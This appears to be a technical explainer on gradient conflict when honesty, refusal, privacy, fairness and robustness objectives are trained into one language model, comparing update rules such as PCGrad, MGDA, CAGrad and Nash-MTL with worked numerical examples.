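# Gradient conflict between safety objectives trained into one model

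## What it means for safety objectives to conflict

Gradient conflict occurs when a small adjustment to a neural network improves it on one training goal but makes it worse on another. The idea comes from multi-task learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with training one model on many tasks. It matters for AI safety because a language model has a single set of weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), so training for honesty, refusal of harmful requests, privacy, fairness and robustness changes the same weights.

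Some of these goals have fairly settled definitions. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, describes honesty as the disposition to give accurate information where the context calls for it, with well-calibrated confidence. Harmlessness is the disposition to avoid output that could directly or indirectly cause harm, which includes politely refusing some requests. Helpfulness is the disposition to carry out instructions and ask for clarification when needed. It is not a safety goal in itself, but it is included here because safety training often reduces it. Privacy means not locating or disclosing other people's sensitive information. Fairness means that a model's answers or errors do not depend improperly on a person's group. Robustness means that the model keeps the other behaviours when someone tries to defeat them, for example by rewording a forbidden request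 until the model answers it (a jailbreak) or planting instructions in a web page for the model to read (a prompt injection).

Developers expect the same model to meet several safety objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model for safe handling of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections, factual errors, deception of users and data leaks. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI also listed a fairness evaluation.

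Safety goals can conflict even before anyone expresses them mathematically. Millière's example of a conflict between honesty and harmlessness is accurate information that someone could use to do damage. A model that favours honesty discloses it, while one that favours harmlessness withholds it or misinforms. Conflict in training is a narrower idea because it applies only to numbers that the training process pushes up or down, so someone first has to turn each goal into such a number.

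### Turning a goal into a number

An objective is a goal in numerical form, either a loss to lower or a reward to raise, and flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss. Developers usually base objectives for honesty and harmlessness on raters' judgments of which of several answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would like an answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. They can use a separate scoring model for each objective. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmlessness, treats the negative of the cost as a second reward, and initially gives each reward a weight of one half.

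Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without the reward model. It measures changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Let *s* be how much more the model now favours the first answer over the second than the frozen copy does, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant. A standard S-shaped function converts *s* into *q*, the model's implied probability that the first answer is better. The loss on that pair is −log *q* if the rater preferred the first answer and −log(1 − *q*) if the rater preferred the second. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained honesty this way, using honesty comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They also used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, so their gradients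 cover only the added matrices.

Developers train for privacy, fairness and robustness in more varied ways. In a classifier, a fairness objective is commonly a penalty on the gap between groups. Robustness often comes from adversarial training, in which an attacker supplies the hard examples; OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker to resist prompt injections. Privacy can be one category of a written safety policy, as in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5. One grading model scores each answer for compliance with the policy and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

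Helpfulness and safety scores can be multiplied rather than added. Under a sum with equal weights of one half, a fully helpful but severely unsafe answer still scores 0.5, as does a perfectly safe refusal that helps nobody. Under the product, both score zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead treats harmlessness as a constraint that the model must satisfy while it is optimized for helpfulness. Most of the theory of gradient conflict assumes the plain sum.

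### What a step on one objective does to another

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each weight in the model. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way, by the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate.

Suppose objectives A and B have gradients *a* and *b* at the current weights, and training takes one step on B alone. The weights move by −η*b*. Over a short enough distance A's loss surface is nearly a tilted plane, so the change in A's loss is its slope times the move:

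change in A's loss ≈ −η (*a* · *b*)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same expression from a Taylor expansion, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step's length. If the dot product is positive, a step on B also lowers A's loss. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and A's loss doesn't change, to first order. If it is negative, A's loss rises, which is called gradient conflict. The relation is mutual because *a* · *b* equals *b* · *a*.

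Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (orthogonal) to +1 (aligned). *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. Dividing by the lengths makes the figure easy to compare across models, but it discards the lengths, which matter a good deal.

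The effect of a step can also be measured instead of approximated. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) takes a trial step on one task, computes a second task's loss on the same batch before and after, and reports one minus the ratio of the new loss to the old. A positive score means the step helped the second task. Unlike the dot product, this score reflects the curvature of the loss surface, and it can differ by direction, since a step on the first task may help the second more than the reverse.

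*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses "interference" to mean a negative dot product between gradients. That leaves no separate word for the outcome people worry about, in which training on one objective worsens measured results on another. "Interference" is a better name for that outcome, whatever the sign of the dot product.

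### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. At their current values, the gradient of its honesty loss is (4, 0), and the gradient of its refusal loss, which is high when the model answers harmful requests, is (−1, 1). The dot product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. The gradients have lengths 4 and about 1.41, so their cosine is about −0.71, which is a strong conflict.

When the model is trained on the sum of the two losses, the gradient is (3, 1), and a step moves the weights by −η(3, 1). The honesty loss changes by −η(4, 0) · (3, 1), a fall of 12η. The refusal loss changes by −η(−1, 1) · (3, 1), a rise of 2η. The step reduces the total loss by 10η, as intended, but makes the model worse at refusing.

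Gradients of (3, 1) for honesty and (−1, 2) for refusal also conflict, but a small step against their sum lowers both losses.

| Honesty gradient | Refusal gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Sum | Honesty loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (−1, 1) | −4 | −0.71 | (3, 1) | falls by 12η | rises by 2η |
| (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.14 | (2, 3) | falls by 9η | falls by 4η |

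Whether joint training does harm therefore depends on the size of the cosine and the lengths of the gradients, not only on the cosine's sign. A small step on the plain sum raises B's loss only when the cosine is lower than minus the length of *b* divided by the length of *a*. With (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the threshold is about −0.35 and the cosine is about −0.71, so B's loss rises. With (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the threshold is about −0.71 and the cosine is about −0.14, so B's loss falls. Such a step can raise the loss only of the objective with the shorter gradient. If both gradients have the same length, it raises neither loss, however sharply they conflict.

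Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They hypothesize that conflict does damage when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. Where the loss surface curves steeply upwards, the slope at the starting point overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other. Several update rules, including theirs, correct conflicting gradients before each step.

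### Weighted sums and Pareto optimality

The simplest remedy is to change how much each objective counts. In a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, the developer multiplies each objective by a fixed weight (distinct from the model's own weights) and trains on the total. If refusal counts three times as much as honesty in the harmful case above, the combined gradient becomes (4, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (1, 3), and a step against it lowers the honesty loss by 4η and the refusal loss by 2η. Any ratio between two and four removes the harm, although the two objectives' gradients conflict as much as before.

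*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions that describe the limit of such adjustments. A model is Pareto optimal if no other setting of its weights is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It is Pareto critical if no small step improves all objectives at once, or equivalently, if some weighted average of the gradients equals zero. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto critical, but the reverse is not true, because a better setting of the weights may exist far from the current one even when no small step improves every objective.

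With two objectives, a weighted average of the gradients can vanish only if one gradient is already zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. A cosine of −0.71, or even −0.99, still leaves some step that improves both. Discussions of conflict often treat it as a forced trade-off, and between two objectives it becomes one only at the very end of the scale. (Three or more gradients can cancel without any two being exactly opposed, as three arrows at 120 degrees do.)

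*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) restates for language models the classical result that a model maximizing a weighted sum of rewards is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive. Any improvement on one objective that made no other objective worse would have raised the sum. The guarantee weakens if an objective has weight zero, since training can leave that objective worse than it needs to be. The guarantee also applies only to the true maximum, which no training run on a large model is known to reach.

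Laboratories also use Pareto terms to compare models. OpenAI calls Astra a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 because it handles harmful requests more safely and is better at helping with legitimate ones. A model can be a Pareto improvement on its predecessors and still be far from Pareto optimal.

### Labels, gradients and results

Saying that two safety objectives conflict may mean that their labels mark opposite answers as better, that their gradients oppose each other, or that a measured result got worse. None of these implies another, so they can't be assumed to form a causal chain.

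In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a pair of answers as conflicting when one answer is better on one objective and the other is better on another. They found conflicts in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, which contains ratings of general answer quality, the share was 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five.

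When two objectives label the same pair of answers in opposite ways, their DPO gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write the gradient for a pair as (*q* − *Y*) times a direction that all objectives share. Here *q* is the model's implicit probability that the first answer is preferred, and *Y* is 1 if the label favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. Opposite labels therefore give *q* − 1 and *q* times the same vector, so the cosine is −1. Both losses are positive, so Li and colleagues go too far when they describe them as negatives of each other. The weighted sum of the losses has a minimum where *q* equals the share of the weight on the objective that prefers the first answer. With equal weights, this is at *q* = 0.5, where the model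 favours neither answer more than the frozen copy did, so contradictory labels on a pair mostly hold the model where it started.

An objective's gradient, though, is an average over many pairs. For example, three pairs, with *q* at 0.5 on each, might push the model's weights equally hard in three directions at right angles. If the honesty and refusal labels agree on two pairs and disagree on the third, the cosine between the averaged gradients is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33, so the gradients don't conflict even though the labels on one pair do. In this idealized setting, the cosine is always one minus twice the share of conflicting pairs, so even the rate in BeaverTails would give a cosine of only about −0.08. Real pairs push in overlapping directions, so the true cosine could be much higher or lower.

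Gradients can also oppose each other even when no pair has two labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) notes that Anthropic's harmlessness data favour concise refusals of inappropriate requests, while its helpfulness data favour detailed answers. If a weight controls answer length in general, the two datasets push it in opposite directions, even though they share hardly any prompts.

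The (3, 1) and (−1, 2) example showed that gradients can conflict without harming either training loss. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives weight decay, an extra loss that keeps a network's weights small, as an example of a conflicting loss that can help. Its gradient can oppose the main task's, but it can still improve accuracy on new data by limiting overfitting. In an image recognition experiment, the researchers started from one half-trained network, took a single step on a target task plus other tasks in varying proportions, and compared the results with training on the target alone. The cosine between the gradients correlated only weakly with the change in performance, and some of the worst drops occurred when the gradients were closely aligned. *ForkMerge* also separates drops that can be avoided by changing the weight on the other tasks from those that persist at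 every positive weight, which the cosine cannot distinguish.

One step on one image dataset is weak evidence, and some research supports the opposite view. *FairBranch* (2023), a work on fairness in multi-task learning, cites earlier research as having identified gradient conflict as the root cause of such losses. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) supports a position between the two. It finds that the effect of conflict on the training loss cannot by itself explain how tasks help or hurt one another, but also that tasks with more conflict early in training end up on sharper, less regular loss surfaces.

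Training on objective A can worsen objective B even if their gradients don't conflict when measured. Suppose a model has one weight, *w* = 1, and the losses are (*w* + 2)² for A and *w*² for B. The gradients are 6 and 2, so they point the same way. One step on A with a learning rate of 0.5 moves *w* to −2, which lowers A's loss from 9 to 0 but raises B's from 1 to 4. With smaller steps, the gradients would have conflicted once *w* fell below zero, which is a reason not to rely on a cosine measured at a single point in training. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that scores of this kind vary a great deal from step to step, so it averages them over training, and it cautions that even the average may differ in scale from the final gains.

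Something similar happens in language models. Bhandari and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and then on its helpfulness comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs on which the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change. Harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4% during the helpfulness stage. No pair had opposite labels in the two datasets, and the gradients were close to orthogonal. Interference therefore occurred without either of the other two kinds of disagreement, at least within the LoRA matrices where the gradients were measured.

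Conflicting labels can do damage even when no training step combines the two objectives' gradients. Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had conflicting labels, and results on both objectives declined as the share rose. One of the methods they tested, DPO soups, trains a separate model for each objective and averages the finished weights, so no update combines the two gradients. At 90% conflict, its results were close to those of the model before preference training, plausibly because the two sets of weights had moved in opposite directions and averaging undid both changes. However, the training sets with less conflict gave a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from. Vu and colleagues found that discarding conflicting pairs indiscriminately could make the trained model worse, because some of those labels carried information that the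 rest of the data lacked.

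## Update rules that correct conflicting gradients

Researchers in multi-task learning have proposed rules that replace the plain sum of conflicting gradients with another combination. Three of them, PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad, recur in work on safety objectives. Each combines the separate gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₖ of *k* objectives into a single vector *d*, and the weights then move by −η*d*. A small step raises no loss as long as *d* has no negative dot product with any gradient.

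The gradients from the two-weight example, (4, 0) for honesty and (−1, 1) for refusal, are a convenient test because a step on their sum raises the refusal loss by 2η.

### PCGrad

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each gradient the part that points against another. If *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ is negative, it replaces *g*ᵢ with

*g*ᵢ − (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ / |*g*ⱼ|²) *g*ⱼ

which is at right angles to *g*ⱼ. Yu and colleagues give the procedure as follows:

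1. Compute every objective's gradient and keep an untouched copy of each.
2. For each objective *i*, go through the other objectives in random order. Whenever the current version of *g*ᵢ has a negative dot product with the untouched *g*ⱼ, apply the formula.
3. Add up the corrected gradients and step against the sum.

In the example, the dot product is −4 and the squared lengths are 16 and 2. The honesty gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the refusal gradient becomes (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3). Its dot products with the original gradients are 8 and 1, so the honesty loss falls by 8η and the refusal loss by η.

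For small steps, this lowers both losses when two objectives conflict, unless their gradients are exactly opposed. Each loss falls by η times its gradient's squared length times (1 − cos²). Here cos² is one half, so each loss falls half as much as it would from a step on its own gradient.

For two convex losses and a small enough learning rate, Yu and colleagues prove that training with the corrected gradients reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the cosine between the two original gradients is exactly −1. In the second case, both corrected gradients are zero and training stops, even if the summed loss could still fall. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove only that training reaches either a point where the gradient of the summed loss is nearly zero or one where the cosine is −1. With more than two objectives, their proof for convex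 losses also assumes that the corrected update stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients.

PCGrad needs one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for each objective, while the plain sum needs only one. PCGrad also has to hold *k* gradients in memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per number, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes, or far less with LoRA.

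### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the direction that does most for the worst-served objective. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. Among all vectors of length one or less, MGDA picks the direction whose smallest dot product with any of the gradients is as large as possible. This turns out to be the direction of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so the rule solves

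minimize |*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ|², where no *w*ᵢ is negative and they add up to 1

and steps against the resulting vector. If the vector is zero, the model is Pareto critical by definition. If it isn't, its dot product with every gradient is at least its own squared length, so a small step lowers every loss. (If some gradient had a smaller dot product, mixing in a little more of it would have shortened the average.)

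For two objectives, the weight on *g*₁ is (*g*₂ − *g*₁) · *g*₂ / |*g*₁ − *g*₂|², limited to the range 0 to 1. In the example, the weight is 3/13, which gives a combined gradient of (2/13, 10/13). Its dot product with each objective's gradient is 8/13, so both losses fall by about 0.62η. MGDA makes these dot products equal whenever two gradients conflict.

For more than two objectives, Sener and Koltun use the iterative Frank–Wolfe method. It starts with equal weights. Each step finds the gradient with the smallest dot product with the current weighted average, then shifts weight towards it using the two-gradient formula. The steps repeat until the weights barely change. For *k* objectives, this needs only a *k*-by-*k* table of dot products, so the extra computation is small compared with computing the gradients.

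With exact gradients, MGDA converges to a Pareto critical point, but it offers no control over which one. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that MGDA can stop at any Pareto critical point, including every point where gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses can stop. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and two losses, *w*² and (*w* − 1)². Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto critical, so MGDA stays wherever it starts in that range. PCGrad also stays at any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, while gradient descent on the sum moves to 0.5.

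Like PCGrad, MGDA needs a backward pass and a stored gradient for each objective. Sener and Koltun found a shortcut for networks in which several output parts share one representation of the input. It computes each objective's weight from gradients with respect to that representation, which needs only one backward pass. On a 40-task face-labelling problem, the shortcut cut training from 429.9 hours to 16.1 and slightly improved accuracy. It doesn't apply directly to language models, which normally use the same output layer for every prompt.

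### CAGrad

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, wanted the protection for the worst-served objective without the arbitrary stopping point. Their rule, CAGrad, searches only near the average gradient *g*₀:

maximize the smallest *g*ᵢ · *d*, subject to |*d* − *g*₀| ≤ *c*|*g*₀|

The constant *c*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, limits how far the update can differ from the average gradient. At *c* = 0 the rule is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. If *c* were allowed to grow without limit, the rule would approach MGDA.

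Searching over every weight in the model would be impractical, so each step solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per objective:

1. Compute the gradients and their average *g*₀.
2. Find the weighted average *g*ᵥ of the gradients that minimizes *g*ᵥ · *g*₀ + *c*|*g*₀||*g*ᵥ|.
3. Step against *d* = *g*₀ + *c*|*g*₀| *g*ᵥ/|*g*ᵥ|.

In the example, *g*₀ is (1.5, 0.5), which has length 1.58. With *c* = 0.5, the minimum in the second step puts all the weight on refusal, so *g*ᵥ is (−1, 1). The update is (1.5, 0.5) + 0.56 × (−1, 1), or about (0.94, 1.06). The honesty loss falls by 3.76η and the refusal loss by 0.12η.

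That small margin depends on *c*. In this example the refusal loss falls only if *c* is above about 0.45. At *c* = 0.4, which Liu and colleagues chose for one of their image datasets, a step would still raise the loss by 0.11η. CAGrad therefore reduces harm to the worst-served objective but does not always remove it.

CAGrad has the strongest convergence guarantee of the three. When *c* is below 1, *d* can't be zero unless *g*₀ is, because *d* stays within *c*|*g*₀| of *g*₀. With a small enough learning rate, CAGrad then converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. The bound on how long this takes grows with 1/(1 − *c*²), so a larger *c*, which gives more protection, may slow convergence. For a non-convex loss, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, although Liu and colleagues describe the end point as a minimum of the average loss.

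CAGrad also needs a backward pass and a stored gradient for each objective. On a set of 50 robot tasks, a training step took 27.8 seconds with CAGrad and 59.8 seconds with PCGrad, whose projections have to run one after another. A version of CAGrad that computes separate gradients for only a random sample of 8 of the 50 tasks took 11.4 seconds.

### The same example under each rule

The three updates have different lengths, which makes the raw changes hard to compare. The table rescales each update so that the step has length η. It also includes Nash-MTL, described below.

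| Rule | Update | Weight on refusal, if honesty has weight 1 | Honesty loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 1 | falls by 3.79η | rises by 0.63η |
| CAGrad, *c* = 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | 2.12 | falls by 2.66η | falls by 0.08η |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 2.4 | falls by 2.22η | falls by 0.28η |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 2.83 | falls by 1.53η | falls by 0.54η |
| MGDA | (2/13, 10/13) | 3.33 | falls by 0.78η | falls by 0.78η |

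Each update is also a weighted sum of the two original gradients. For example, PCGrad's (2, 3) is 1.25 × (4, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1), so refusal counts 2.4 times as much as honesty. All four rules weight refusal between two and four times as much as honesty, which is the range that removes the harm. Unlike a fixed weighting, they recompute the weights at every step from the current gradients. Whether this works better than a tuned fixed weighting is an empirical question.

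### Rules that set weights

Some methods adjust the weight on each loss without changing the direction of its gradient. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the weights so that tasks train at similar rates. The target length for each weighted gradient is the average length across tasks multiplied by a factor that is larger for tasks whose loss has fallen less since the start of training. After each batch, a second, small optimization adjusts the weights to bring the gradients closer to their target lengths, then rescales the weights to a constant total. An exponent controls how strongly the rule favours slow tasks, and at zero the rule aims for equal lengths. With two objectives, equal lengths are enough to ensure that the combined update does not increase either loss, to first order. GradNorm usually measures gradients only in the last layer that the tasks share,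 and doing so added about 5% to training time on an indoor-scene dataset.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the objectives as players who must agree on an update. Its method, Nash-MTL, chooses the update *d*, within a length limit, that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of *g*ᵢ · *d*, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for objective *i*. The logarithm gives more weight to a gain for an objective that is gaining little. The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients, in which each gradient's weight is one divided by its dot product with *d*. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the direction of the update, so an objective can't dominate just because its loss is on a larger scale. The method assumes that no gradient is a linear combination of the others unless the model is already Pareto critical. It also needs every objective's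 gradient. Recomputing the weights only every few steps made training up to ten times faster, but noticeably reduced performance in some cases.

On a quantum chemistry benchmark, Navon and colleagues found that models trained with Nash-MTL were on average 62% worse than separate models, compared with 113% for CAGrad, 121% for MGDA, 126% for PCGrad and 178% for a plain sum of the losses. A simple baseline that also ignores the scale of the losses was 78% worse. Most of Nash-MTL's advantage here therefore seems to come from correcting for scale, and a smaller part from its bargaining method.

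Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *FAMO*, point out that methods which use every task's gradient need time and memory that grow with the number of tasks. FAMO adjusts the task weights during training so that the losses fall at balanced rates, while its time and memory use stays constant however many tasks there are. The researchers report results comparable to or better than those of gradient-manipulation methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. For a large language model, the savings in time and memory may matter more than small differences in the direction of the update.

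### When PCGrad should help, and the early tests

Yu and colleagues turned their hypothesis about unequal lengths and high curvature into a theorem about a single step on two objectives. It gives conditions under which PCGrad reaches a lower total loss than the plain sum:

- The cosine is at or below −2|*a*||*b*| / (|*a*|² + |*b*|²). This threshold is −1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge.
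- The curvature along the step is high enough.
- The learning rate is large enough for that curvature to matter.

The example meets the cosine condition, since its cosine of −0.71 is below the threshold of −0.63. It can't meet the curvature condition, which would require more curvature along the step than the theorem's upper limit allows, so the guarantee doesn't apply. To first order, PCGrad lowers the total loss by 9η and the plain sum lowers it by 10η, so protecting refusal makes the total improvement slightly smaller unless curvature makes up the difference.

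The PCGrad experiments covered image recognition and simulated robots. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, one network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. Adding PCGrad to a stronger architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, PCGrad solved all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of a set of 50, while ordinary shared training solved fewer than half of each. Separately trained agents eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the set of 10 and 15 million more for the set of 50. Using only the direction or only the length of PCGrad's update worked less well than using both.

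The evidence for the hypothesis itself is more limited. Yu and colleagues tracked the conditions on only two robot tasks, over the first 100 iterations. Consistent with the hypothesis, large differences in gradient length accompanied most conflicts until the model began to solve the second task, and then became less common.

PCGrad did less well in later comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' runs of 2 million steps on the 10 robot tasks, the success rate was 49% for a plain shared model, 72% for PCGrad, 83% for CAGrad and 90% for a separate agent per task. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad reached 50% and CAGrad 52%, a difference too small to show which is better given the variation between runs.

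MGDA's results vary widely between tasks. Sener and Koltun trained one network to read two overlapping digits, and with MGDA it matched the accuracy of separate networks, at 97.26% and 95.90%. That was about one point better on each digit than training on the plain sum of the losses. When Liu and colleagues used MGDA to train an image classifier with only 500 labelled images and two auxiliary losses, accuracy fell from 67.05% to 49.27% because MGDA largely neglected the main task. Rules that treat every loss as equally important are a poor choice when some losses are only auxiliary.

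### More objectives, and what the optimizer does afterwards

PCGrad can fail to remove conflicts when there are three or more objectives. It corrects a gradient against the others one at a time, so a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, show that the final update may then conflict with different objectives depending on the random order of the corrections. Their rule, GradOPS, removes from each conflicting gradient the whole component that lies in the span of the other gradients. The corrected gradients, and any sum of them with non-negative weights, then conflict with none of the original gradients. A single setting adjusts the weights to favour either the dominant or the neglected objectives. Zhu and colleagues prove convergence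 to a Pareto critical point for any number of objectives. If the correction reduces every gradient to zero, GradOPS falls back on MGDA.

*ConFIG* (2024) achieves the same property with a different method. It scales every gradient to length one and finds the direction that has the same positive cosine with all of them. It then takes a longer step when the gradients agree and a shorter one when they oppose each other. With two objectives, its direction is the same as Nash-MTL's.

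All these guarantees apply to the vector *d*, but developers usually pass *d* to an optimizer such as Adam, which averages it with earlier updates and rescales each entry separately. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, explain that either operation can bring the conflict back. By default, 90% of Adam's running average comes from earlier steps, when the gradients may have been quite different.

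On its first step, Adam's rescaling divides each entry of the update by its own size, leaving only the signs. Every update in the table has two positive entries, so Adam takes the same step, (1, 1), whichever rule is used, including the plain sum. That step lowers the honesty loss by 4η and doesn't change the refusal loss.

Hattler and colleagues' three-line fix compares Adam's step with the ConFIG direction, drops every entry where the signs differ, and enlarges the rest to compensate. On three physics equations, this improved accuracy by 19% to 28% over ConFIG with Adam. The fix guarantees agreement only with the ConFIG direction. They observed agreement with each objective but didn't prove it. They also describe a concurrent method, Gradient Update Alignment, which projects Adam's step onto the set of directions that conflict with no objective. This is geometrically more exact but needs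 a harder computation at every step. The tests used small networks that solve equations, so neither method has much bearing yet on language models.

### Large steps, noisy gradients and chosen weights

The protection is also only first-order, so a large step can still increase a loss. In the earlier one-weight case with losses (*w* + 2)² and *w*², the gradients at *w* = 1 don't conflict, so PCGrad doesn't change their sum. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step moves *w* to −3, and the second loss rises from 1 to 9.

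Noise causes a subtler problem. Training normally estimates each gradient from a small batch, and a rule that responds to conflict also responds to conflict that exists only in the batch. Suppose a model has one weight and the honesty gradient is 1 on every batch. The refusal gradient is 1 on half the batches and −2 on the rest, so its true value is −0.5. The true gradients are opposed, so MGDA with exact gradients wouldn't change the weight. On single batches, though, its update is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which on average favours honesty at refusal's expense. More training doesn't average this error away. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge with such gradients, and researchers are still working on versions that cope with noise, such as *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate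 Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026). Yu and colleagues see one benefit in noise because it makes two batch gradients unlikely to be exactly opposed, so PCGrad will rarely get stuck.

For safety training, the most important difference between the rules may be how they treat weights that the developer chooses. Suppose a developer decides that refusal matters three times as much as honesty and multiplies its loss by three, so that its gradient becomes (−3, 3). PCGrad's update changes from (2, 3) to (2, 5), and the original refusal loss now improves three eighths as much as the honesty loss, up from an eighth. The weighting has no effect on Nash-MTL, whose direction doesn't change. MGDA does the opposite of what the developer intended, because it equalizes the improvement in the weighted losses. The original refusal loss now improves only a third as much as the honesty loss, where before the two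 improved equally.

CAGrad follows the weights in the long run, because its guarantee also holds when *g*₀ is the gradient of a weighted sum. Some papers add a separate priority setting to other rules. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives each player in the Nash bargain its own preference weight. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) changes PCGrad so that each step keeps one randomly chosen gradient intact and corrects only the gradients that conflict with it. Gradients from important tasks are more likely to be chosen.

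That last change can raise the refusal loss in the two-weight example. If refusal's gradient stays intact, the update is (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3), and both losses fall. If honesty's stays intact, the update is (4, 0) + (0, 1) = (4, 1), which raises the refusal loss by 3η, more than the plain sum does. Bohn and colleagues report gains of up to 4.6% over PCGrad on a driving model, but a developer who needs refusal never to get worse would have to set the probabilities carefully.

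### Conflicts keep occurring

*Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that, compared with ordinary joint training, these rules reduced the number of gradient conflicts only slightly in some cases and increased it in others. The study tested PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad and GradDrop, a rule that randomly drops conflicting entries, on four image datasets. It recorded the cosine between every pair of task gradients throughout training.

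The rules change the update step but not the losses or the sharing of weights, so the next batch can produce the same conflict. Two gradients also have to oppose each other as a model nears a Pareto optimal point. Frequent conflict can therefore mean that training has gone well, so the number of conflicts is a poor measure of whether a rule is working.

Shi and colleagues responded by changing the network. Their method, Recon, trains for a while and counts how often the tasks' gradients in each shared layer conflict beyond a chosen threshold. It then gives every task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts and retrains from scratch. On a dataset of overlapping digits and clothing images, Recon raised PCGrad's average performance from 1.04% below separate models to 0.04% above them, while the model grew from 42.8 to 43.4 megabytes. On the 40-task face dataset, Recon lowered PCGrad's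 average error from 8.64% to 8.36%, but the model grew by more than half. Ordinary joint training without Recon did slightly better on that dataset, with an error of 8.33%.

Separate layers suit tasks with separate outputs, such as labelling an image and estimating its depth. Honesty and refusal have to shape the same answer, so a language model with a copy of a layer for each would also need a way to choose between the copies or combine them for every prompt.

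## Tests against a tuned weighted sum

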